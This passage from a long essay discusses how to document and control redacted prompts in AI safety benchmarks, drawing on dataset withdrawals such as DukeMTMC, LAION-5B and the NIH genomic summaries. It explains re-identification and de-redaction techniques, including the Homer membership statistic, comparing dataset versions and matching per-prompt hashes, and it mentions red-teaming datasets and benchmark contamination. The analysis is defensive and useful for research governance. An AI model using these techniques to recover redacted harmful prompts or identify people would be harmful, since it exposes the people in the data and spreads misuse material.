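| Whether individual entries lack information, and why | 120 entries have no text, but the question may not cover them |
| Whether the dataset relies on outside resources | Yes, forum links and an older dataset |
| Whether anyone could identify a person from it | Yes, through the linked posts |
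| Whether people knew about the collection, agreed to it and could withdraw | Almost certainly not, for the forum posts |
| Which tasks the dataset is unsuitable for | Training models to comply with harmful requests, or looking for the people who wrote the posts |
| Whether older versions remain available | Important if any older version contained the full text |

Source links fall under the datasheet question about outside resources. Creators should say whether the linked pages will last, whether an official archive exists and whether any restrictions apply. Gebru and colleagues wanted these answers partly to help people reconstruct a dataset they can't access. That is useful when the original file has disappeared, but a publisher who listed every archive of the 60 forum posts would help readers undo the redaction. Keeping an unredacted older version online has the same effect, because anyone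 can compare the two versions. People could do this with Re-LAION-5B, a cleaned version of a large image dataset, and the original.

The question about missing information seems the natural place to report a redaction, but its note is confusing: "This does not include intentionally removed information, but might include, e.g., redacted text." Redacted text is normally text that someone removed intentionally. The note most likely means that dataset creators should report text that somebody else had already blacked out, as in a court record, but not text they removed themselves. Their own removals belong under a later question about processing, which gives "removal of instances" as an example but doesn't require creators to say how many they removed or why.

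### How Anthropic answered in 2022

With *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022), Anthropic released 38,961 conversations in which paid workers had tried to make AI models say harmful things. The team answered "No" to the datasheet's question about whether any information was missing from individual entries. Elsewhere in the datasheet, the team explained that it had searched the conversations for details such as addresses, phone numbers and social security numbers, and had removed every conversation that the search caught.

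Both answers are correct. The note excludes intentional removal, and the team had removed whole conversations, so the remaining ones were complete. Answering Gebru and colleagues' question about larger sets, which mentions withheld entries, would have revealed the removal, but the team left that question out of its datasheet. The team also didn't say how many conversations it removed, and readers can't calculate the number because the paper's table of attacks adds up to exactly the number released.

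In other ways this datasheet is better than most. Ganguli and colleagues published the search filter, warned that some personal details might remain, and said they had kept the raw data, though they didn't say how anyone could ask to see it. Removing conversations that contained phone numbers probably had little effect on their findings. But a developer could give the same datasheet answers after removing 120 prompts that its own model had failed.

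The team could have given a count with very little effort. Tan, Chua and colleagues (2026) report that they constructed 10,438 prompts for *VEILED-SH*, a benchmark of indirect messages about suicide and self-harm, and that the benchmark has 10,003, so readers can see that 435 prompts, about 4%, dropped out.

Redaction is also part of data processing, which dataset creators tend to neglect in datasheets. *Completeness of Datasets Documentation on ML/AI repositories* (2025) found that creators gave the most complete information about a dataset's uses and the least complete about how they had collected and processed it.

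### The NeurIPS checklist

Researchers who submit a paper to NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, complete a checklist on research practice. One item covers whether the paper describes safeguards for releasing data or models with a high risk of misuse, such as scraped datasets. Researchers answer yes, no or not applicable and briefly explain why. The guidelines suggest usage rules, restricted access or safety filters. They also tell researchers who release scraped data to describe how they avoided including unsafe images, but don't mention unsafe text.

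Three papers from 2026 show how much the answers vary. *HelpBench*, a test of the safety and privacy advice that models give, answered yes and explained that its questions were picked by hand and reworded so that nobody could link them to the original Reddit posts. *MentalBench*, a test of psychiatric diagnosis, also answered yes, but justified this only by pointing to an appendix. *Probe Before You Edit*, which presents a method of designing drug molecules, answered no and added that it discussed possible misuse but documented no specific safeguards. This answer is more informative than the bare yes from *MentalBench*, although a hurried reviewer might prefer the yes.

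None of these researchers had to say what they had removed. A team could blank out 120 prompts, answer yes to a question about safeguards because redaction is one, and give no further details.

### The 2026 rules for datasets

NeurIPS has stricter rules for papers that introduce a dataset. These go to a separate track, which the conference renamed Evaluations and Datasets in 2026. In its call for papers, NeurIPS requires authors to make their data available to reviewers at submission, without reviewers having to request it personally. If the conference accepts the paper, the authors must make the dataset public by the deadline for the final version, or the paper may lose its place in the proceedings.

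NeurIPS (2026) allows two exceptions relevant to redaction. Authors may keep a private set of test items, for instance to avoid contamination, if they describe it in the paper and the public data is the main contribution. They may also restrict access to sensitive data if this serves the public good. The access procedure must be open to a large section of the public, give approved users the data quickly and be guaranteed to last for many years. The conference can reject a paper without review if its authors misuse this exception.

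Under these rules, the publisher of the 1,000 prompts could withhold its 20 unpublished items. It could probably also require approval for access to the self-harm posts and the dangerous-capability prompts. But blanking out those 100 prompts with no way to request access fits neither exception well. The NeurIPS position is sensible and much like that of the journal editors in the H5N1 case.

### What metadata can record

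Dataset authors must also submit a Croissant file, which records the dataset's name, licence, files and columns in a form that software can read. In 2026 the track's chairs began to require further fields on what they call Responsible AI. Vanschoren, Palla and colleagues (2026) explain in *Responsible AI metadata requirements for the Evaluations and Datasets Track NeurIPS 2026* that the aim is to help researchers understand when and how they can use the data.

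The final NeurIPS rules require eight of these fields, including the dataset's limitations, biases, personal information, sources and processing. An earlier version of the page listed 20, including separate fields for missing data, changes to the data and maintenance plans. The shorter list is less work for authors, but it has no obvious place to describe a redaction. Authors can do so under processing or limitations, but an automatic check can confirm only that the field contains text, not that the text explains the redaction.

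The field for sources creates a different problem because authors must give the address of every dataset from which theirs derives. The publisher would therefore have to name the older dataset that contains the 40 dangerous-capability prompts. That is much less revealing than naming it beside each redacted prompt, especially if the benchmark draws on several older datasets. If it draws on only one, readers can tell from the field where to find the missing text.

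*TEDI* (2025), a set of indicators for comparing dataset documentation, comes closer to what redacted datasets need. Its indicators include whether the creators mention which private content they excluded and whether they redacted material that belongs to others. But publishers don't have to follow it.

### Deprecating part of a benchmark

Some useful rules come from a 2022 framework by Sasha Luccioni and colleagues for deprecating datasets, which means telling people to stop using them. As *A Critical Field Guide for Working with Machine Learning Datasets* (2025) summarises it, whoever deprecates a dataset should give the reasons, a timeline, a plan for removing it and limiting the side effects, a way to appeal, and rules for later access, usually for research, legal or historical purposes. Researchers should also have to confirm in later papers that they aren't using a deprecated version.

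*Deprecating Benchmarks* (San Joaquin, Gipiškis and colleagues, 2025) adapts the framework to AI tests and adds partial deprecation, in which the publisher withdraws or repairs the faulty parts and keeps the rest. The publisher should then explain which parts are still valid and how to interpret old results, give the new version its own number, and name someone who can arrange authorised access.

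Redacting 120 of the 1,000 prompts in a published benchmark is much like deprecating part of it. A score on the 880 visible prompts isn't comparable with one on the full set, so the two versions need different version numbers. An appeal process would also give researchers an alternative to rebuilding the text when they suspect that a redaction hides mistakes.

Few publishers do any of this. Curty, a researcher at the University of California, Santa Barbara, writes that datasets are rarely retracted. San Joaquin and colleagues suggest a reason: benchmark creators may resist deprecation to protect their earlier work and reputation. The same motive could lead a publisher to redact prompts without announcing it.

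### What the standards leave out

A publisher could follow all these standards and still not explain why it removed each piece of text, whether it kept the source links on purpose, or whether others may restore the text. Anyone who wants to rebuild the text needs to know all three.

Readers can't guess the answers, because publishers sometimes leave out text that they expect readers to restore, as two recent studies of Reddit posts show. *Understanding Help Seeking for Digital Privacy, Safety, and Security on Reddit* (2026) released labels and web addresses instead of text so that other teams would retrieve only the posts that users had not deleted. For *Like a Therapist, But Not* (2026), a study of people who use AI for mental health support, the plan was likewise to share labels and post identifiers so that researchers with suitable access could reproduce the work.

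Other teams are more restrictive. *Beyond the Flag* (2026) describes a collection of posts about suicide that is open only to named researchers at identifiable institutions. They must agree not to share the data, contact the people who wrote the posts or try to identify them, but they can request code for reconstructing the collection. The data agreement for *MindTailor* (2026), a study of emotional support, also forbids sharing even an excerpt of a post or linking the people in the data to any outside information, such as an account on another website.

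Someone who saw only a row with a link and no text couldn't tell which of these policies applied. Papers and agreements explain the policies, but someone who copies the file into a derivative dataset may not include those documents.

Datasheets would need only a few extra questions to document redaction well. *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* (2025) reaches the same conclusion about security. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends recording decisions about gaps in data "so that the next user does not have to reverse-engineer them". With redacted prompts, reverse-engineering the publisher's decision could mean recovering the removed text.

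### A redaction record for the 1,000 prompts

A complete record for the hypothetical benchmark could fit on one page. The version below assumes that the publisher has issued a corrected release without the forum links and without the older dataset's name beside each of the 40 prompts. It starts with entries for the whole benchmark:

- **Version:** 1.1, released 1 December 2026
- **Prompts:** 1,000, of which 880 are public and 120 redacted
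- **First model's refusal rate:** 95.0% on the public prompts, 92.0% on all prompts
- **Second model's refusal rate:** 93.0% on the public prompts, 92.1% on all prompts
- **Contact:** a shared team address, with a reply promised within 14 days
- **Appeals:** a named reviewer outside the publisher's team

The other entries differ by group.

| Entry | Self-harm posts | Dangerous-capability prompts | Held-back test items |
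|---|---|---|---|
| Number redacted | 60 | 40 | 20 |
| Reason | Privacy, and risk to vulnerable readers | Risk of misuse | Contamination |
| Method | Prompts and model replies masked, rows kept | Prompts and model replies masked, rows kept | Prompts and model replies masked, rows kept |
| Source links | Removed | Removed from rows, with the older dataset named only in the general list of sources | None |
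| First model's refusals | 33 | 34 | 17 |
| Second model's refusals | 45 | 39 | 19 |
| Access | Publisher runs tests, and approved reviewers may read disputed posts | Approved reviewers | Publisher runs tests |
| Restoration by others | Not permitted, including from archives | Private checks only, without publishing the text or a list of the prompts | Guesses must not be presented as the originals |
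| Next review | 1 December 2027, or when an author asks | 1 June 2027 | When the publisher retires the items, and by 1 December 2027 |

The record gives scores for the full benchmark, so researchers don't have to rebuild the prompts to compare the models, as many would be tempted to do. The first model leads on the public prompts, but the second is slightly ahead on the full benchmark, mostly because it refuses 12 more of the self-harm posts. Readers no longer have to work with a 12-point range of possible scores, but they do have to trust the publisher's figures, which is why the record also names a reviewer and offers access.

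The rule for restoring redacted content has to suit the reason for the redaction. A publisher that removed licensed pictures, for example, would keep the links and invite readers to use them. A well-meaning researcher can learn from the rule what the publisher wants and whom to ask, even if the rule doesn't bind outsiders.

Review dates matter because the reasons for a redaction can expire, and without a date the publisher may never reconsider it. A retired test item no longer needs protection from contamination, and a dangerous prompt may become harmless once a defence exists.

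The publisher can also put two short codes in every redacted row, one for the reason and one for the restoration rule, and describe those two columns in the Croissant file. Someone who copies the rows into another dataset would then copy the rule too, unless they deleted it.

### Which details should stay vague

A record of removed content can give exact totals, overall scores, a contact address and a review date, because an attacker gains almost nothing from them and the placeholders already show that something is missing. Some other details could show attackers where to look, which is a good reason to omit those details but not the whole record.

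Documentation should give the reason for removal as a broad category, such as "risk of misuse", without explaining what makes a particular prompt dangerous. Narrow categories are risky too, because listing a redacted prompt under the name of a specific pathogen would reveal its subject.

The documentation should also describe sources vaguely. For the self-harm posts, it shouldn't name the forum or the year, because Reagle found quoted messages more easily when a report gave those details. If the person who wrote a post asked for its removal, the publisher can include it in a total but shouldn't mark its row, since that would draw attention to someone who wanted privacy.

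The publisher should report results by group rather than by prompt. A list of the hidden prompts each model answered would show anyone who later restored the text which requests work. Results for very small groups can reveal the same thing, so the publisher should combine those groups.

Hashes need similar care. A hash is a short code calculated from a text, and the same text always produces the same code. One hash for the whole unredacted file lets the publisher show later that it hasn't changed the prompts. But a separate hash for each prompt would undo the redaction of the 40 dangerous-capability prompts, because anyone with the older dataset could hash every prompt in it and see which ones matched the published hashes.

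A publisher could use a vague reason such as "risk of misuse" to cover prompts that merely embarrassed it. The publisher can reduce this problem by keeping a second, private record of the specific reason for each redaction and showing it to the outside reviewer. The reviewer can then say publicly how many of the 120 redactions seemed justified.

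## What happened when datasets were withdrawn, cleaned or copied

Even a publisher that documents a redaction well can have no control over copies downloaded earlier. Several publishers learned this after withdrawing or cleaning datasets about real people. A researcher who wants to rebuild redacted prompts could cite some of these cases as proof that removal is pointless, so it matters who kept the data, what they did with it and how much the publisher could still control.

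### Two face datasets that outlived their withdrawal

In April 2019, researchers at Duke University took down DukeMTMC, a collection of campus videos for testing software that tracks people from camera to camera. The same month, Microsoft took down MS-Celeb-1M, which contained about 10 million pictures of people Microsoft called celebrities, though many were fairly ordinary citizens. Two reports, one in the Financial Times, had found that companies tied to mass surveillance were using both datasets and that the people shown hadn't consented.

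Peng, Mathur and Narayanan (2021), in *Mitigating Dataset Harms Requires Stewardship*, studied what the withdrawals achieved, along with Labeled Faces in the Wild, a popular face dataset that its creators never withdrew. They listed the derivatives of all three datasets and found roughly 10,000 papers that cited the datasets or their better-known derivatives. They sampled 946 of these papers, including one in five of those for each withdrawn dataset. Peng read the sample and recorded which data each paper had used.

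The sampled papers from 2020 used DukeMTMC data 73 times and MS-Celeb-1M data 54 times, which suggests several hundred uses in all. Few of them involved the original files.

| What the 2020 papers used | DukeMTMC | MS-Celeb-1M |
|---|---|---|
| Original dataset | 1 | 11 |
| Derivative datasets | 72 | 17 |
| Models already trained on the data | 0 | 26 |

A single derivative, cropped from the Duke videos to test whether software can match a pedestrian across cameras, accounted for 63 of the 72. It was still online, but the team couldn't find the original anywhere. Duke's withdrawal therefore removed the file it controlled, but nearly all the later use came from files it didn't control. An earlier blog post by the same team, Peng, Mathur and Narayanan's *Facial recognition datasets are being widely used despite being taken down*, found a similar pattern, counting 135 papers that used the Duke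 data after the takedown, at least 116 of them through derivatives.

Some of the researchers may have done nothing wrong. A paper published in 2020 could describe work from before April 2019, or its writers may never have heard about the withdrawal. The study also can't show how much more people would have used the data if it had stayed up. Use may eventually fall. *An investigation of licensing of datasets for machine learning* (2023) found only four GitHub projects using MS-Celeb-1M in December 2022, compared with 21 in the Princeton team's count. But those 21 were projects that offered trained models, and the later search relied on dataset names, so the two counts may not be comparable.

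Neither publisher told people to stop using the data. One of DukeMTMC's creators apologised in the student newspaper for breaking the ethics board's rules, but the dataset's own page simply disappeared. Microsoft said it had removed its dataset "because the research challenge is over". By contrast, the creators of Tiny Images, another withdrawn dataset, asked people to delete their copies. According to *Benchmark Data Repositories for Better Benchmarking* (2024), creators often withdraw datasets without explanation, which can leave researchers unsure whether they may still use them. The deprecation framework described earlier is meant to prevent this.

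Taking down the pages also removed the licences. Microsoft's licence had prohibited redistributing the pictures, but people who later found a copy could no longer easily learn this. Duke's licence had allowed non-commercial sharing and adaptation from the start, so Duke had little legal ground to object to the derivatives.

Peng and colleagues also found five Reddit posts in which people asked for copies of the withdrawn datasets. Two mentioned or linked to the privacy investigations. One came from a student who needed DukeMTMC for a thesis because every paper on the subject used it. Withdrawing a standard test creates demand for copies unless the publisher offers another way to compare results.

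Almost anyone with some programming skill could have rebuilt one DukeMTMC derivative after its creators took it down. Another derivative was still online, and so was a script for making the removed dataset from it.

### The links removed from LAION-5B

In 2022, the German non-profit LAION released LAION-5B, a list of about 5.85 billion links to pictures on the web, with a short text for each. Developers used parts of it to train the image generator Stable Diffusion. LAION never distributed the pictures, so users had to download them from the links.

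In December 2023, Thiel reported in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* that the dataset included many hundreds of known images of child sexual abuse. He mainly compared the pictures' digital fingerprints with lists kept by child-protection organisations, but also used software to pick out likely new cases, which outside parties verified. Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse* states that the researchers viewed no abuse images and reported the images' web addresses to organisations in the US and Canada.

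LAION withdrew the dataset on 19 December. After talking to Hamburg's data protection regulator, LAION (2023) added in its notice that the GDPR required immediate deletion of such data. LAION could delete its own files and urge others to do the same, but it could not control pictures people had already downloaded. Thiel told 404 Media that anyone who had downloaded the full dataset possessed abuse images unless they had taken extraordinary measures to avoid it.

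LAION released the cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, in August 2024. Its partners supplied about 16 million hashes of known abuse images and links, according to the announcement (LAION, 2024). LAION had hashed the pictures in its own dataset in 2023 to stop anyone from secretly swapping the picture behind a link, so it could compare the two sets of hashes without opening any links. It removed all 2,236 matches, along with links that Human Rights Watch had reported because they might reveal private details about children.

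LAION calls 2,236 an upper bound because many of the links were probably dead. This holds for images on its partners' lists, but hash matching can't find images that nobody has reported. Thiel's software had found some unreported images, so the true number in the original dataset may well have been higher.

LAION also complained that it learned of the Stanford findings from a Bloomberg journalist only a day before publication, and that earlier notice would have let it act sooner. The complaint is fair, because although the Stanford team had told the organisations that could get the pictures taken down at their source, it could have told LAION as well.

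### What a comparison of versions gives away

If LAION had deleted only the 2,236 matched links, anyone could have compared the old and new lists to get a short list of links to suspected abuse images. Those links were about one in 2.6 million in the original dataset, so deleting only them would have made them far easier to find.

LAION avoided this by also removing many harmless links. It dropped links to pictures that its software had rated as very likely unsafe if their text also contained suspicious words. That removed about 65 million links, or 1.1% of the dataset. Anyone who compares this version with the original gets a list in which about one link in 29,000 matched the hashes. A second, stricter version leaves out about 176 million links.

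People who still had the old dataset could also use the new list to clean their copies. If they deleted every link that wasn't on the list, they would remove the illegal ones without learning which they were. Duke and Microsoft had offered nothing similar to people who had made derivatives of their datasets.

The protection is imperfect because LAION picked the additional links for looking suspicious rather than at random. It also depends on child-protection organisations getting the pictures themselves removed from the web. But LAION's approach is much better than deleting only the dangerous entries.

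Deleting harmless entries as cover would work badly for a small benchmark. Suppose the publisher of the hypothetical 1,000 prompts had released them all and then decided to withdraw 120. If it deleted another 380 harmless prompts as cover, 24% of the missing prompts would still be sensitive, and half the test would be gone. Masking hides the sensitive prompts even less well, since each placeholder shows which row to look up in the old version. An old copy of the benchmark would also contain the text itself, whereas LAION's old list contained only addresses, many of them dead. A small publisher therefore has to redact before the first release. After that, it can mostly only ask the sites that host the old version to restrict it.

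Because of the cleaning, researchers can no longer exactly repeat training runs that used the original links. Similarly, later copies of BookCorpus can't replace the one used to train BERT. But the need to repeat a run exactly would not justify restoring the abuse links.

### Three takedowns and what followed

In May 2016, Emil Kirkegaard, a Danish master's student, and a colleague published data on nearly 70,000 users of the dating site OkCupid. *Researchers Caused an Uproar By Publishing Data From 70,000 OkCupid Users* (Hackett, 2016) reports that the data included usernames, political views, drug use and sexual details. They argued that the data was already public and that they were only presenting it "in a more useful form", but users could see another user's answer to a question only if they were logged in and had answered it themselves.

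According to Retraction Watch's *Publicly available data on thousands of OkCupid users pulled over copyright claim* (2016), the people who released the OkCupid dataset kept the usernames partly because they had forgotten to collect the text of users' profiles and could use the usernames to fetch it later. Each username worked like a source link, and it made the person much easier to identify.

The Open Science Framework, which hosted the file, learned of the problem on a Wednesday and that evening asked Kirkegaard to remove the file or make it private. By Thursday morning he had password-protected it, and the site had blocked access to all earlier versions. The site removed the file on Friday after its own review, before it dealt with a copyright claim that OkCupid filed the same evening. Kirkegaard told Hackett that he might republish the data after doing more to hide people's identities.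 Nobody seems to have counted the downloads from the days when the file was open.

A faster removal had a worse result in 2024. Daniel van Strien, who worked for the dataset-hosting company Hugging Face, uploaded one million posts from the social network Bluesky, with usernames. Silicon Republic's *Bluesky dataset for AI training removed from Hugging Face* (2024) dates the upload to 26 November and the removal to the next day. Van Strien apologised for violating principles of transparency and consent.

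Others then published larger collections. Yan's *A Spark of the Anti-AI Backlash (on Bluesky)* notes that new datasets appeared within 24 hours. 404 Media's *Your Bluesky Posts Are Probably In A Bunch of Datasets Now* describes datasets of two million, eight million and 298 million posts, and at least six others. Some creators mentioned research, while others seemed to be mocking the people who had complained. None of the creators needed van Strien's file, because Bluesky has a public feed of everything its users post.

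The removal may not have caused the larger datasets. Hundreds of people had complained before van Strien took the file down, and their anger alone may have attracted the imitators. Still, the case shows that removing a file gives little protection while its source stays open.

In April 2025 an uploader called nyuuzyou restored a dataset that had been taken down. The *Dataset Card for Archive of Our Own (AO3)* says it contained about 12.6 million works from Archive of Our Own, a fan fiction site. According to Fanlore's *Theft of Fanworks Perpetrated by nyuuzyou*, copyright notices had led to this and several related datasets being deleted or disabled by 23 April, but the uploader had already posted them again. Fanlore is a wiki run by the same non-profit as the archive, so its account isn't neutral, though Hugging Face's own page confirms the takedown. A host that removes a dataset can't stop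 the uploader from posting it on another site.

### Pooled genetic data at the NIH

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) kept much more control over the data it restricted in 2008. It had been publishing summaries of studies that compare the DNA of people with and without a disease. The summaries showed how common each genetic variant was in a whole group, and the NIH had assumed that nobody could pick out an individual from averages over hundreds of people.

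A team that included Nils Homer and David Craig showed that this was wrong. Suppose someone already has a person's genetic profile. For each position in the DNA, Y is the share of the person's two copies that carry a certain variant (0, ½ or 1), P is the variant's frequency in the general population, and M is its frequency in the study group. The method calculates:

D = |Y − P| − |Y − M|

If D is positive, the person is closer to the study group than to the population. For a variant with a frequency of 40%, a participant with two copies raises the expected frequency in a group of 1,000 to 40.06%. Chance alone typically shifts the figure by about one percentage point, so a single position can't show whether someone took part. But over tens of thousands of positions, the chance differences largely cancel out while the participant's small effects add up. An average D clearly above zero therefore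 suggests that the person took part and, if the group consisted of patients, that they have the disease.

NIH (2008) reports that the agency removed the summaries from its public databases on 25 August and required researchers to apply for them. The agency knew of no case in which anyone had used the method against its data, and an attacker would have needed data on at least 10,000 positions in the person's DNA. American Scientist's *DNA Research Commons Scaled Back* describes scientists' concerns that having to seek approval could delay or prevent some studies of disease.

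Ten years later the NIH reopened most of the summaries but kept extra protection for more sensitive studies, such as those of isolated communities or stigmatised conditions. In *Access to Genomic Summary Results*, two NIH officials explain that similar results had kept appearing in journals and other public databases throughout the restriction, yet they knew of nobody identified this way outside research meant to show that it was possible. The absence of known cases is only moderately reassuring, since someone who secretly identified a participant would have no reason to report it.

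Controlled access let the NIH correct mistakes that Duke couldn't have corrected. NIH's *Summary of Database of Genotype and Phenotype (dbGaP) Policy Compliance Violations* (2018) lists 38 incidents in about 11 years, compared with more than 42,000 approved requests for data. In one incident, a dataset included someone who had withdrawn from the study. The NIH knew which 49 users had downloaded it, so it contacted them and confirmed that they had destroyed their copies, though it presumably had to rely mostly on their word.

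In another incident, an approved user gave restricted data to a journal that had asked for it during peer review, and the NIH had the journal and its reviewers destroy it. A researcher who has signed an access agreement therefore needs permission even to show a few disputed prompts to a reviewer. The NIH also found that people could work out human DNA sequences from bacterial data it had posted openly. It filtered the files again and removed other data that someone could have used to reconstruct the human sequences. A benchmark publisher would do much the same by deleting the source links as well as the prompts.

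### Government data that volunteers restored

Restoring withdrawn data can also serve the public. Since early 2025, volunteers have been copying US government data that agencies have removed or might remove. *SciopStories for WDPD2026* (Henrik, 2026) presents 12 examples from SciOp, a site for sharing these copies. They include infrastructure maps used in disaster planning and a Justice Department report on domestic terrorism that the government took down in 2025. Henrik, an open critic of the administration, describes the report's removal as an attempt to hide facts about right-wing violence. Keeping an official report available is valuable whether or not he is right about the motive.

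These copies are much easier to defend than a copy of the Duke videos. The government produced the material for the public, the public has an interest in checking what its government removes, and most of the files aren't about private individuals. The infrastructure maps are harder to defend because they might also interest an attacker, though they had been public before. One of the 12 datasets was leaked and had never been published, so it needs a separate justification.

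### Whether failed removals justify restoring

The cases differ most in how much the publisher, or the site that hosted the data, could still do after the removal.

| Case | Reason for removal | Who kept or remade the data | Later use | Remaining control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DukeMTMC | Filming broke ethics rules | Makers of derivatives | Research on tracking people | Its own page |
| MS-Celeb-1M | No ethical reason given | Other websites and model makers | Face recognition | Its own page |
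| LAION-5B | Links to abuse images | People with earlier downloads | Training AI models | Its own files and access to the clean version |
| OkCupid | Privacy, then a copyright claim | Unknown | Unknown | All versions on one site |
| Bluesky | Lack of consent | Strangers who collected new posts | Some research, some mockery | The first file only |
| Archive of Our Own | Copyright | The original uploader | Intended for AI training | Takedown notices |
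| NIH summaries | Risk of identifying participants | Approved researchers | Research on disease | Who had access, and requests to delete |

Removal failed to end the data's use in several of these cases, but that doesn't justify restoring it. The students in the Duke videos hadn't consented to surveillance research in 2019, and they still hadn't after hundreds of later papers. Each new copy also gave Duke one more file to trace. If "others already have it" were a good enough reason to restore data, anyone could make a removal illegitimate by ignoring it.

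Restoring data was defensible when there was an argument for it besides the data's availability. The NIH itself decided to reopen its summaries, after consulting researchers and the public, because it judged the benefits large and the risk small. The volunteers' best argument is that the government's files belong to the public. Anyone rebuilding the 40 dangerous-capability prompts would also need a reason beyond the fact that an older copy is still public.

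The record also probably makes removal look less effective than it is, because journalists and researchers write about withdrawals mainly when copies keep circulating. For example, if 10 of 100 withdrawn datasets kept spreading, and nine of those 10 were written about but only three of the other 90, readers would hear of 12 withdrawals and see a failure rate of 75%, although the true rate was 10%. These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real ones. Even for US government data, the Data Rescue Project, a volunteer group that tracks removals, says it is impossible to tell how many datasets have disappeared since January 2025.

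Peng and colleagues chose DukeMTMC and MS-Celeb-1M because they were the most cited of the withdrawn face datasets, which also made them the most likely to have derivatives. Less popular data can disappear. Of the 38 datasets and derivatives in the study, the team couldn't find three and found two more only in a web archive. A little-used safety benchmark may be more like those five than like DukeMTMC, so a researcher who rebuilt its redacted prompts could be restoring text that had almost disappeared.

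## Ways to check results without rebuilding the prompts

Researchers who consider rebuilding redacted prompts usually want to check a published score or test another model, and they can often do both without rebuilding them. They can ask the publisher, apply for access to the prompts, have someone who has them run the test, or use substitute prompts. These methods differ in what they can verify and in how much the researcher must trust the publisher.

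### Asking the publisher

Emailing a dataset's creators takes almost no effort and works more often than people might expect. Most of the creators Assenmacher's team contacted replied within days.

A publisher is more likely to agree to a small request. A researcher who suspects an arithmetic mistake in the hypothetical benchmark can ask for a table with one row for each of the 120 hidden prompts, giving its group and whether each model refused it. The publisher can shuffle the rows and leave out the identifiers so that nobody can later match the results to restored text. Similarly, in *BioDisclose*, Zhu, Liu and Gu (2026) plan to share the labels for their benchmark of 480 requests for sensitive biomedical information separately from the raw text, so that others can repeat the statistics.

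If a researcher doubts the grading, the publisher could ask a second person to regrade a random sample, or describe the borderline cases in general terms. But the researcher still has to trust the publisher's results, because the numbers in a made-up table can also add up correctly.

### Controlled access and BioDisclose

Controlled access lets an outsider read the redacted text under agreed conditions. BioDisclose is a good example because its results are striking and people will want to check them. Zhu and colleagues wrote 24 scenarios, presented each in 20 ways, for instance as part of a scholarly document, and graded five models' replies on a four-level scale from refusal to a complete procedure. Claude Sonnet 5 did best, giving detailed technical content in 9.2% of its replies, while Qwen 3.7 Max did so in 64%.

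One release plan makes public the risk categories, grading rules, code, overall results and versions of the scenarios without sensitive details. The unredacted high-risk prompts and the most dangerous replies stay private. Under the plan, researchers who want access to them should state their purpose, intended use, institutional affiliation and how they will handle the data. Approved users should agree not to pass the material on, reproduce sensitive parts in public or use it to make models more capable. They may receive only the part they need.

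With this access, an outsider could check almost anything. For example, the team's automatic grader matched the final human labels on 91.2% of the 250 replies in a test sample, but an outsider would have to read the replies to learn whether the grader's errors favoured one model.

The plan is weaker on procedure. Zhu and colleagues write only that they "may" provide access, and they set no deadline for a decision and offer no appeal. Asking for an affiliation could also exclude a capable researcher who works alone.

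Tan and colleagues chose lighter access rules for VEILED-SH, their benchmark on suicide and self-harm. Users must log in, share their contact details and accept conditions before they can download the files. The team can then contact them if it has to withdraw a prompt, but the rules wouldn't stop someone who gave a false name.

Stricter checks take more work. For *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools*, Carter and Butchello (2026) interviewed people who had set up or considered managed access. Those at smaller organisations mentioned hosting bills, legal fees and the staff time needed to verify users. Hosting 120 prompts costs almost nothing, but someone has to review applications for as long as people use the benchmark.

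The publisher can hand that job to a third party. Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology* describes how the company did this for a paper in *Science* on AI-designed proteins that could evade the safety checks of companies that make DNA to order. A non-profit called IBBIS receives requests for the sensitive data and code, a committee of biosecurity experts reviews them, and approved users sign an agreement suited to the material they will see. *Science* accepted the arrangement. Its editors had wanted a similar access plan for the redacted H5N1 research but never got one.

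### Tests that the publisher runs

A publisher can keep its prompts private and still test models for outsiders. MLCommons does this with AILuminate, which has 12,000 public practice prompts in each language and another 12,000 private ones for the official test. The prompts cover 12 kinds of hazard, including self-harm and weapons that kill indiscriminately.

In *AILUMINATE* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025), a set of specialised models judges the replies of the system under test, and people rate a small share of them to check the models' accuracy. The system receives one of five grades, mostly based on how many unacceptable replies it gives compared with a reference system. "Good" covers anything from half to one and a half times as many as the reference system, so one system with that grade can fail three times as often as another. For the top grade, a system must fail on fewer than 0.1%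 of prompts, or fewer than 12 in 12,000.

Having two sets of prompts also helps detect contamination. If a model does much better on the practice prompts than on equally difficult private ones, its developer may have trained it on the practice set.

Outsiders can't tell from an official grade whether the private prompts are any good, because they can't check them for faults. They also have to trust MLCommons to keep the prompts away from developers, even though employees of Google, Meta and other companies that build models helped to create the benchmark. Ghosh and colleagues warn that no evaluation can guarantee safety, and the first version of their benchmark tests only single prompts and replies, not longer conversations.

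More simply, the publisher of the hypothetical benchmark could run the 120 hidden prompts on any model a researcher names. The researcher could check the grading by submitting two dummy systems, one that refuses every request and one that pretends to comply. If the grading works, the publisher should report 120 refusals for the first and none for the second. This would detect a broken grading program, but not deliberate cheating by the publisher.

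### Sending the analysis to the data

In a secure research environment, outsiders can run their own analyses on the text without taking a copy away. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) describes how approved researchers submit code to run on the data and receive only results that have passed a check. One of its examples is OpenSAFELY, which researchers use to study health records in England. They write their code using dummy data, the system runs it on the real records, and a public log lists what they ran.

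A researcher could use the same method to count refusals with a different grading program, look for repeated prompts, or measure how much the hidden prompts differ from the public ones. The method works best for downloadable models, because the prompts never have to leave the secure machine. With a commercial model, the developer would receive the prompts and would have to agree not to keep them. Someone also has to inspect the results before release, since a program could leak the text a little at a time.

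A program may not detect that a post labelled as self-harm is about something else, so a researcher may need to read the posts to check the labels. A virtual enclave lets them do this on a remote machine that the data never leaves. SOMAR, a social media archive at the University of Michigan, has an enclave that is the only place where outside researchers can work with data from a large study of Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 US election. For another collection of Meta's data, they can choose between SOMAR's enclave and Meta's own secure environment. A researcher who is critical of Meta has reason to choose SOMAR's because Meta doesn't run it.

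Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that secure environments are expensive to run, and they want the US Congress to fund one that small laboratories can use. Their cost estimate reflects the computing power needed to train AI models on biological data, but for 120 short prompts, a locked-down laptop in a university library might be enough.

### Substitute prompts

If the publisher releases good substitutes, many researchers won't need the original prompts. *HelpBench*, for example, consists entirely of reworded questions. The team took 450 questions from Reddit, had a Gemini model reword them and then edited each one by hand. Where possible, the researchers also removed or changed names, ages, platforms and other details. They wanted to avoid exposing the posts to an audience their writers hadn't expected, and to stop models from recognising memorised text.

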